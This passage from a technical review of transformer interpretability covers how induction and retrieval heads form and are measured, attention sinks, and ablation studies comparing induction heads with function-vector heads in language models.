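Model size had no detectable effect, but the estimate is still fairly uncertain. Over the 140-fold range of sizes, the confidence interval allows the largest models to need anywhere from about half to almost twice as many updates as the smallest. All the models above 350 million parameters also came from one family with a single batch size and context length. By contrast, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that whole capabilities, such as completing patterns, arise at random times during training,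 and on average earlier in larger models. The timing of induction heads was much less random in Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs, with a standard deviation of at most about 16%. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a capability may need more than the first appearance of a head.

The Pythia models were trained on batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula gives about 820 million tokens. This fits Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B, where the best head was about four times as selective as chance at 1.1 billion tokens and a head had reached 125 times by 2.1 billion. In OLMo 1B, another public model, Xu found the first clear induction heads at about 10 billion tokens and three of them at 23 billion. These figures are upper limits on when the heads formed, since few early versions of the model are available.

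In experiments on artificial tasks, induction heads form more slowly when contexts are longer, which seems to contradict the formula's benefit from longer contexts. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect on a look-up task, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports it. A head that starts by attending evenly to all tokens gives the right one a weight of 1/100 in a text of 100 tokens but only 1/1,000 in a text of 1,000, so the signal that would increase this weight starts out weaker. Aoyama and colleagues agree that long texts make retrieval harder. In ordinary text, though, a longer context also adds tokens to each update and contains more repeated word pairs, and these advantages seem to outweigh the difficulty.

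Forming induction heads earlier does not always lower a model's final loss. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of training text, increasing the batch size up to 64 lowered the final loss. Increasing it further raised the loss, even though induction heads continued to form after fewer updates.

### Word pairs that repeat

Aoyama and colleagues' models formed no induction heads with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Over 95% of sequences this short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so a head that copies earlier continuations would almost never be useful. With the context fixed at 64 tokens, increasing the share of sequences with a repeated pair made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not clearly change when it began to rise. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the sequences had a repeated pair.

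They separated two properties of the text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of them, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

They then generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, imposed different values of the two properties on the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 small models. A fitted curve marks where the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5:

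reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The reliability must be about 0.89 if 1% of tokens are repeats, about 0.37 if 10% are, and still about 0.16 if 90% are.

Reliability matters more than frequency for whether induction heads form. They formed in training on text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not on text with the values swapped, even though repeated pairs made up 9% of all tokens in both cases. This makes sense because, at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies would usually promote the wrong token.

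In a further experiment with fully artificial text, repetition alone was not enough. When the process generating the text chose each token independently of the one before, the prefix-matching score stayed low even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. This is surprising, since copying would still have improved prediction. Other measures showed some induction-like behaviour, so the models may have used the repeats in a different way. Close to the boundary, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if the text also had categories of similar words and a few very common words among many rare ones, as natural language does.

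### The training examples responsible

Chen and colleagues asked which examples in a real training set cause induction heads to form. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. These functions are usually used to estimate the change in the model's loss, but here they estimated the change in a single head's behaviour, and the calculation covered only that head's parameters.

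The most influential 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML files, database entries, and meaningless strings that repeat the same few letters. Examples that helped one induction head generally helped the others too.

To test whether the examples estimated to be influential actually had an effect, Chen and colleagues retrained the Pythia models with changed data. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the copying heads or held them back. Duplicating such examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples made hardly any difference. The models' ability to use long contexts improved or worsened along with the heads, although repetitive text could also affect that ability in other ways.

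No particular batch of data triggered the change. Influential examples were spread evenly over training, and those from before or after the critical period worked about as well when moved into it. Models trained with examples removed and models trained with examples duplicated eventually reached similar scores. Induction heads continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during the period. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, cutting the batch size to a twentieth should roughly triple the number of updates needed, so we would expect the heads to form later but still form.

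Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential examples and write programs that generate more text of the same kind. They identified these examples using the smallest Pythia model, but the synthetic text raised the prefix-matching score by 10% to 16% in all four sizes. In the largest, with 160 million parameters, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, compared with 0.521 when the synthetic text was based on that model's own influential examples. Small amounts of synthetic text worked better than the same amount of influential natural text, but with 100,000 examples the natural text was better, probably because the synthetic patterns became monotonous.

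### Heads that lose the pattern

The number of induction heads settles early, but which heads they are can keep changing. Xu checked every head in three models at ten points in training. Of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. The final sets have just three to six heads, so a single head changes this share a lot. In OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the two strongest early induction heads gave the correct token over 150 times as much attention as an average one. By the end of training, this had fallen to three times or less. In OLMo 1B, the set gained heads without losing any.

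Some of the heads that lost the pattern turned into attention sinks, and the model no longer needed them for induction. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token, and induction still depended on them even though they no longer passed the test for induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that function-vector heads, which carry a summary of a task instead of a particular token, also emerge later than induction heads. Some of them could therefore have started out as induction heads.

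## How much of the attention in a trained language model is retrieval?

The prefix-matching score identifies heads that can copy from random tokens, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's attention goes to copying on ordinary text. Oskin measured this for Mistral-7B on four novels. About 60% of the attention weight went to sinks, and about half of the rest went to the current token and the 64 before it. The usual targets of copying heads got only about 6% of the non-sink weight. But a few heads that look up earlier occurrences of the current word did more to explain the model's predictions than any other group Oskin tested.

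### Heads that copy out an answer

Research on retrieval in large models began with a search for individual heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One needle recommended that visitors to San Francisco "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" when the sun is out. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if its largest attention weight falls inside the needle, on the same token that the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is

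(number of needle tokens the head copied) / (number of tokens in the needle)

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In every model they tried, about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, which they summarise as less than 5%. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the same paper, report that at most 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5.

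An ordinary induction head can earn much of the copying score. Once the model has written "eat a", the head can match "a" with the "a" in the needle and attend to "sandwich". Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, points out that a retrieval head is supposed to find the answer to a question, while an induction head only continues a repeated pattern. The copying score doesn't distinguish the two, except perhaps at the start of the answer, before the model has written anything to match.

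A high score also doesn't prove that retrieval is hard, because the score depends only on which position has the largest weight. A head that gives the right token 5% of its weight gets full credit if no other token gets more, while a head that gives the right token 40% gets no credit if the start marker gets 50%.

### Scoring heads by the question

A test for exact copying can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) instead scores each head by the total attention weight a question token gives to the relevant passage, averaged over the question's tokens. This requires knowing which passage is relevant, but not what the answer is. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the 32 heads with the highest scores were also among the top 32 for copying. Two random sets of 32 from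 the model's 1,024 heads would share one head on average, so the two lists are related, though most of their heads differ.

A head may also give weight to a passage for reasons unrelated to the question, such as the passage's position. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the weight again with an uninformative question and subtracts the result. A head that gives the passage 0.10 with the real question and 0.08 with the uninformative one scores 0.02. The paper applies this method to eight models that accept sound and video, using videos that contain a six-digit number either as speech or as text on the screen. In every model, fewer than a tenth of the heads account for half of the total positive score. Between 69% and 83% of the top 5% of heads for speech are also in the top 5% for screen text. The overlap is smaller between spoken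 digits and pictures of objects, so the kind of thing the model has to find seems to matter more than whether it is in the sound or the image.

Even two scores based on the same needles can pick out different heads. Bayram first checked how often a head's largest attention weight, at the position where the answer begins, fell anywhere in the needle. By this measure, 4% to 9% of heads qualified in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bayram then ranked the heads by a stricter score, based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. The number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 47% for OLMo-2-7B and 22% for Qwen2.5-7B. With lists of equal length, 22% means that about 36% of the heads on each list are also on the other.

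### Stable heads, changing steps

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test to each token of the answer separately instead of averaging across them. Their needles contained random strings of letters and digits. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 copied at least once. The overlap between the heads copying at one step and at the next was only 28%.

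Three months later, in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) described retrieval heads' behaviour as highly stable and largely independent of the input. They put the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document, then, for each head, averaged the total attention weight from each token in the second copy to the first copy. They consider one such document enough to sort all of a model's heads. The 15% with the highest averages count as retrieval heads and keep access to the whole text, while the others can attend only to nearby tokens and attention sinks.

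These findings are compatible because one concerns the heads' average scores and the other concerns which heads are active at each step. Suppose that one head copies the odd-numbered tokens of every needle and another copies the even-numbered ones. Both have an average score of 0.5 on any text, so their ranking by average score never changes, even though a different head is active at each step.

Lin and colleagues' figures also fit this picture, although they interpret them differently. They compared the active heads with a fixed list of the heads that copy most often on average. The overlap fell from 35% for a list of 20 heads to 12.4% for a list of 100, and they concluded that even a long list misses most of the active heads. But the overlap has to fall when the list is much longer than the set of active heads. If all 13 active heads were on the list of 100, the overlap would be only 13%,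 so 12.4% means that nearly all the heads active at a typical step are among the top 100. The model seems to use different members of a fairly stable pool at each step, at least when it copies random strings.

Wu and colleagues had also seen signs of this. In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

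| Source | What a head must do | Cut-off | Heads that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | give its largest weight to the token being written | average above 0.1 | 3–6% |
| Bayram | give its largest weight to any part of the needle | average above 0.1 | 4–9% |
| Wang and colleagues | give the evidence more weight when the question calls for it | top 5% | 5%, by definition |
| Zhou and colleagues | give weight to the first copy of a repeated passage | top 15% | 15%, by definition |
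| Lin and colleagues | give its largest weight to the token being written | a single step | about 1% per step, 23% at least once |

(The last row is for Llama-3.1-8B.) The often-quoted figure of 5% therefore depends heavily on the definition and the cut-off.

The same heads mostly keep their role when developers train a model further. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between the head scores of base models and those of versions adapted for long texts or chat, or expanded into a larger architecture. The correlation between separately trained model families was close to 0. We should expect this even if the families work in the same way, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

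Longer texts somewhat change which heads count as retrieval heads. According to *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), 71% of the text retrieval heads found with 128,000 tokens of context were also in the set found with 8,000. Attention weights can also change with length. In *DYSCO* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew, the question-scored heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5% at most steps, but the weight they gave it fell sharply.

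A "retrieval head" can also come close to hard retrieval on one query and blend thousands of tokens on another. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, attention for the word "Galápagos" in a long passage was so spread out that it took about 8,000 tokens to account for 90% of the weight. For a question about a needle, two tokens held 96.6%.

### Why weight on a sink is not a read

All these scores concern selected heads and test questions, so they don't tell us how much of a model's total attention is retrieval. To find that out, we first have to deal with attention sinks, which take up the weight of heads that have nothing useful to read. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention went to the start marker, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to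 the first token?*

They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. If the start marker's value vector had length 0.1 and all others had length 1, a head with 95% of its weight on the marker would output a vector of length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. Such a head changes the residual stream very little, even though its attention looks hard.

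In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that a simple version of this behaviour requires a sink. When a trigger token appears, the model must output the average of the token vectors so far, excluding the start marker. At every other position, it must output 0. If a head gives some of its weight to ordinary tokens away from the trigger, it has to map those tokens to values near 0, but then it can't output their average when the trigger appears. It can avoid this conflict by putting nearly all its weight on the start marker away from the trigger, since the average excludes the start marker and its value can therefore be 0.

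The proof shows that in a one-layer softmax model, the attention weight on the marker must approach 1 at every position except the trigger as the error approaches 0. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. The task doesn't require a sink if the weights don't have to add up to 1. A model that sets negative attention scores to 0 and uses the positive ones directly can solve the task exactly with no weight on the marker.

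*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why so many heads can use the same sink. A few early feed-forward blocks make the vectors of certain tokens extremely long. Normalisation then scales these vectors down and makes them nearly identical, whatever the prompt. Their keys therefore hardly vary, so any head can learn a query that matches them. In layer 2 of Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the start marker's vector in the residual stream was 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's was 712 times as long. Later newlines had vectors of ordinary length.

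Barbero and colleagues think that sinks also stop tokens' vectors from blending into each other over many layers. When they replaced one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, other tokens' vectors changed much more if the prompt had no start marker. But removing the marker also puts the model in an unusual situation, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect.

In the two layers Oskin tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed the model's predictions more than setting the head's output to 0 did. If the head needed information from its sinks, switching it off should have done more harm. Sinks also appear when retrieval fails. In Wu and colleagues' tests, when a model invented an answer instead of finding the needle, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the beginning of the input.

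### A census of 1,024 heads

Oskin recorded where all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B put their weight at 102,400 positions in 100 passages from four novels. Each passage was 2,048 tokens long. Oskin counted the weight on sinks separately and sorted the rest by where it landed.

| Where the weight lands | Share of non-sink weight | Rough share of all weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 60% |
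| Current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21% |
| Distant content words | 18.4% | 7% |
| Distant function words and punctuation | 17.3% | 7% |
| Induction and copying targets | 5.9% | 2% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and similar | 5.8% | 2% |

"Distant" means at least 65 tokens back. If a passage contains "tell the coach" and the model has just read another "the", attention weight on "coach" counts as induction, and weight on the earlier "the" or on "tell" counts as copying. Induction also includes matches determined by a middle-layer vector instead of the token itself.

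The 5.9% figure probably understates how much attention depends on matching, because the census counts only the token after the latest occurrence as an induction target. The induction heads in small transformers average over many matches. If heads in Mistral-7B do the same, much of their weight falls on tokens after older occurrences. The census would put that weight in other categories, such as distant content words. But weight on a distant content word doesn't necessarily retrieve anything the model uses.

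The sink share also depends on what counts as a sink. Besides the start marker, Oskin counted newlines, the first 64 positions of each passage, and any token with more than 5% of the passage's weight. Most of the first 64 positions hold ordinary words, so some attention to them may be genuine reading. But Oskin thinks that most of the weight on distant function words serves the same purpose as a sink, and counting it would raise the total. The sink share ranged from 35–39% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2, while the mix of other categories hardly changed with depth.

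Oskin describes a sink as the place where a head puts its weight when it has nothing to contribute. The census suggests that this is rarely all or nothing. In half of the heads, fewer than 4% of positions had at least 90% of their weight on sinks. Much of the sink weight must therefore come from heads that are also attending to other tokens. In these cases, a sink can weaken a head's output without shutting it off. For example, if a head puts 60% of its weight on sinks with tiny values, it passes on its usual blend of the other tokens at 40% strength.

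Individual heads rarely specialise in one category. Only one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head gave its largest category 23% of its non-sink weight. Distant content words were the largest category for 490 heads, but only a few percent of heads pass a copying test, so the census is much looser than that test.

The result depends on how broad the categories are. A head that spreads its weight over the last 64 tokens counts as diffuse because Oskin divides that range into several bands. After Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly purely local. The census shows that few heads spend most of their attention on one narrow operation when the input is a novel, but it doesn't rule out specialised heads.

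A token's influence on the prediction depends on more than its attention weight. A weight of 0.02 on a value vector of length 10 contributes as much to the head's output as a weight of 0.2 on one of length 1, and later layers may amplify one contribution and leave the other unused. Averaging attention over positions also hides rare but important retrievals. If a head puts all its weight on the right token at 2% of positions and on a sink everywhere else, only 2% of its attention goes to retrieval, but it may determine the prediction at those positions.

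The shares could also differ for other kinds of text, since novels contain fewer exact repetitions than code or legal documents. Oskin acknowledges that the shares for sinks and distant words depend on passage length. The census covers only one model.

### What the distant reads predict

Oskin then tested whether the position a head attends to helps predict the model's next token. Oskin started with a fixed forecaster that uses only the words in the text, added rules based on attention, and measured how much more often the forecast matched Mistral-7B's top prediction. Rules based on heads that mainly attend to the current token, the previous one or those 9 to 16 places back raised this agreement by at most 0.08 percentage points. The positions these heads attend to therefore hardly help predict the next token, though the heads may still gather information that later layers need.

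Distant reads were more informative. Oskin used half of the novels to pick 16 "reader heads", which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and tested them on the other half. The rule was to predict the token that followed the occurrence these heads attend to. Oskin then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The two selections shared 13 heads, all in layers 15 to 22 of the model's 32.

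| How the rule chooses the earlier occurrence | Gain in first test (points) | Gain in second test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 reader heads | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| All 1,024 heads together, without sinks | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| The latest occurrence | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The occurrence with the most frequent continuation | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| A random occurrence | 0.30 | 0.49 |

A gain of 1.6 points is about 3,700 additional matches in each test of more than 230,000 positions. Four methods that were more elaborate but used only the text gained between 0.83 and 0.96 points. One of them picked the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. Adding the reader heads to the best of these methods gained another 0.9 points, so the heads' choice of occurrence contains information that the text-only methods miss.

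For example, after "to pay the", the heads found the continuation "coach" in an earlier "to tell the coach" from the same scene. When the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong, the token before the chosen occurrence differed from the token before the current word in about 80% of cases. Short matches are bound to be common in these cases because Oskin selected ones where the longest match gives the wrong answer. Oskin also didn't measure how often the preceding tokens differ among all the candidates.

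The test shows that these heads' attention carries information about the model's predictions, but not that the heads cause them, because Oskin didn't remove any reader heads to see whether the predictions changed. Oskin's rule also included copying the next token, which the heads may not do. On single-token matches, 4 of the 13 shared heads favoured the earlier copy of the current token more strongly than the token after it. These four might pass on a location that another head uses, as the first-layer head does in pointer arithmetic.

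The reader heads also respond to exact matches. Across all heads, a token that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times as much attention as an average token at the same distance, rising to 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. For the reader head with the strongest preference, the ratios were 21, 176 and 147.

Oskin sees this as the same exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found in small transformers. The jump from one to two matching tokens fits their formula well. In the simplest version of the formula, a third matching token would multiply the weight by the same factor again, but in Mistral-7B the third token had a much smaller effect. One possible reason is that tokens further back count for less, which the general formula allows. Another is that heads that already put most of their weight on two-token matches have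 little weight left to add.

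## What breaks when copying heads are removed?

Researchers have removed copying heads from many models, though Oskin didn't remove Mistral-7B's reader heads. Without induction heads, models are worse at repeating arbitrary text and gain less from a long context, but larger models can usually still infer a familiar task from a few examples. That ability depends more on function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task instead of a particular token.

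### Two measures and several ways to remove a head

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its input without any change to its parameters. Researchers measure it in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is how often the model answers correctly after seeing some solved examples, such as completing "hot: cold, up: down, big:" with "small". The other measure is the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues used it to track the phase change and called it the in-context learning score. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) renamed it the token-loss difference to avoid confusion with few-shot accuracy.

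A large token-loss difference doesn't mean that a model predicts well. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and a "looped" one that runs some of its layers twice. The looped model's loss fell more from early to late tokens, but it was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text.

Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. If one number in a head's output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, mean ablation changes it by about 0.1 at most, so the model loses only what the head adds for this particular text. Zero ablation changes it by about 5, so later layers receive values that never occurred in training, which can cause further damage. Removing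 any heads may do some harm, so researchers also remove the same number of random heads for comparison.

The measured effect of removing a head can depend on how it is removed. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studies how small models copy numbers from their written reasoning into their answers. Zeroing a single head in a Gemma model lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, but under mean ablation the heads mattered as a group. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) instead made heads attend evenly to the whole text, so that they could no longer select parts of it but still passed on a blend. This weakened models' tendency to continue a repeated list with the item that came next, but less than switching the heads off completely did.

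### How strong the original case was

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including ones that match related tokens, are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They meant in-context learning as measured by the token-loss difference. Besides the phase change and the models with shifted keys, their evidence included more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced the token-loss difference. They graded their own evidence as follows:

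| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, from correlations and mechanism |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, from correlations |

For large models, part of their evidence was that many of their measurements change smoothly as models grow. The simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. Yin and Steinhardt later found that the balance between two kinds of head changes with model size, which weakens this argument for few-shot tasks.

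### Heads that carry the task

Copying alone doesn't solve the antonym example. An induction head that matches the colon after "big" attends to "cold" and "down" and promotes them, but both are wrong. The right answer requires something closer to an instruction to give the opposite. A function vector is a vector inside the model that acts like such an instruction, and function-vector heads are the heads whose outputs form it.

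To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt first average a head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. Finally, they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average:

function-vector score = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, without the replacement)

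If the replacement raises the probability of "small" from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt also added up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the network. In most models, this recovered most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers.

The study used 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others to prevent leakage, with 10 examples per prompt. The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly by function-vector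 score.

Because of this correlation, removing many induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation, but when removing one type of head, they spared any that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. For example, to remove 10% of the heads by induction score in a model with 1,024 heads, they would take the 102 highest-scoring heads but skip any that are among the top 20 or so function-vector heads.

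| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | about the same as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | larger reduction in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | large drop | smaller reduction |

Induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, but the gap between them widened as models grew. Before the exclusions, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, so earlier studies probably attributed some of the effect of function-vector heads to induction heads.

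The exclusions don't completely separate the two kinds of heads, because they spare only the top 2%. Some of the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed must also have copied somewhat. This may matter little, because most heads score low on both measures, so even a head at the 95th percentile might not copy much. In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation affected the token-loss difference more than removing random heads did. This is harder to explain, because Olsson and colleagues found their strongest effects in small models. The two groups used different models, and sparing the heads that scored high on both measures may also have hidden part of the effect.

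Some function-vector heads begin as induction heads. In the Pythia models, many had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. These heads may instead keep copying but take on other functions as well, which would lower their induction scores. The stepping-stone explanation doesn't cover the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second explanation doesn't easily explain why accuracy falls so much when function-vector heads that do little copying are removed.

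We could test the first idea by preventing induction heads from forming. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) comes close, with a training method that gives models no credit for predicting tokens that simple copying would get right. By the end of training, copying accuracy on artificial sequences was 66% lower than in an ordinary model, and 89% lower in a stricter version. The models did worse on most tasks whose answers appear in the prompt, but they still learned more abstract tasks. So strong copying doesn't seem necessary for abstract in-context learning, although some copying remained.

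### Why the two measures disagree

The token-loss difference can hide damage that is equally large at every position. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the ablations with exclusions and measured the loss at each position separately. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by an amount that soon levelled off. Removing induction heads did less harm early in the text, but the harm grew with position. Here is an example with invented numbers:

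| | Loss on 50th token | Loss on 500th token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

Removing function-vector heads raises the loss more at both positions, but only removing induction heads changes the difference between them. In the study's ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for late tokens. In the looped model, and in a model grown from 4 layers to 36 by copying its own layers during training, induction heads eventually mattered more for late tokens. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads in the original four layers. In all three models, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

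Induction heads matter more for few-shot accuracy when the model has to take the answer from the prompt. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, gave models examples that sort words into sports, plants and animals. When they replaced the category names with arbitrary symbols, removing 50 induction heads lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads. With the normal names, removing the induction heads barely lowered accuracy, probably because the models could rely on what they had learned in training.

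School mathematics problems fall in between. The prompts included ten worked solutions, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy when intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50 | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 250 | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 250 | 89% | 51% | 87% |

Song and colleagues suggest that the models have to copy intermediate results into later steps. But the researchers didn't exclude function-vector heads from removal, so some of the damage may come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. Llama-3-70B also lost no accuracy when they removed its top 100 induction heads.

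### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes at least two routes for copying. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. For example, "waxwing" may be split into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before copying it, a token head attends to "w", while a concept head attends to "wing", by which point the model has processed the whole word.

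To test for concept heads, the researchers use a text that ends with "w", the first token of a repeated "waxwing". They record a head's output at the position before this "w" and insert it into a prompt where "waxwing" hasn't occurred. If this raises the probability of "ax", the token after next, the head probably carries information about the whole word. To test for token heads, they use random tokens and measure the probability of the next token. Few heads rank near the top on both tests.

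Feucht and colleagues then gave models a list of ten words and the start of a matching list, such as the same words in English translation. They removed the top heads of each kind using mean ablation.

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | little change | large drop |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

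These results are for Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, perhaps because token heads can also help with the meaning of such words.

Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. For instance, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

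Concept heads also work across languages. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The two kinds of head are related, however, and in both Llama models the same head ranked first for concept copying and for function vectors.

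### Late layers can find a name, but need its context

Copying a name exactly requires more than attending to it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, tested Qwen3-8B on questions such as "what is my friend's name?", where the prompt gives the name. To find out which of the model's 36 layers can retrieve the name, they allowed only a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers to read it:

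1. They ran the model on the real prompt up to the start of the window and saved the vector at the name's position.
2. They inserted this vector into a prompt with a placeholder instead of the name, and ran the layers in the window.
3. They moved the vector at the last position into a fresh run of the placeholder prompt, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

Windows in the first half of the network never produced the right name. In the second half, two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while the layers around 24 contributed little. Preventing 8 layers at a time from attending to the name caused the most failures in the same two groups.

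"Alone" needs qualifying here, because the name's vector had already passed through the earlier layers. The test also accepted other forms of the name, such as "Albert" for "Einstein", and left out prompts on which the model failed once the surrounding tokens could no longer attend to the name. Early layers also helped indirectly. The late windows did better when other layers could attend to the placeholder, even though it contained a competing name. This may be because early layers help to work out where the answer is.

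In another experiment, He and colleagues stopped the surrounding tokens from attending to the name but let the last position attend to everything. Almost half of the answers identified the right person in a different form, such as "George" for "Orwell". For two of the five types of prompt, many answers were wrong. For example, the model output "Mouse" when asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" is a person's name. For these two types, the last position also gave the name much less attention than normal. Restoring that position's normal attention weights made nearly all the answers refer to the right person again.

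Letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name in layers 5 and 6 only was enough to recover many of the exact copies. These tokens generally don't store the name, since the model almost always failed when the last position could read only them. But a fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", sometimes carried enough information to recover the name. A false description, or one as general as "a human", made little difference.

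The answers with "George" fit the distinction between meanings and tokens, because the model retained information about who the person was but lost the exact form of the name.

### When other parts take over

Ablating one part of a model may have no visible effect if another part can do the same job. In Feucht and colleagues' task of copying English words, the model could still copy the words when either its token heads or its concept heads were removed, so neither experiment shows that it normally uses either set.

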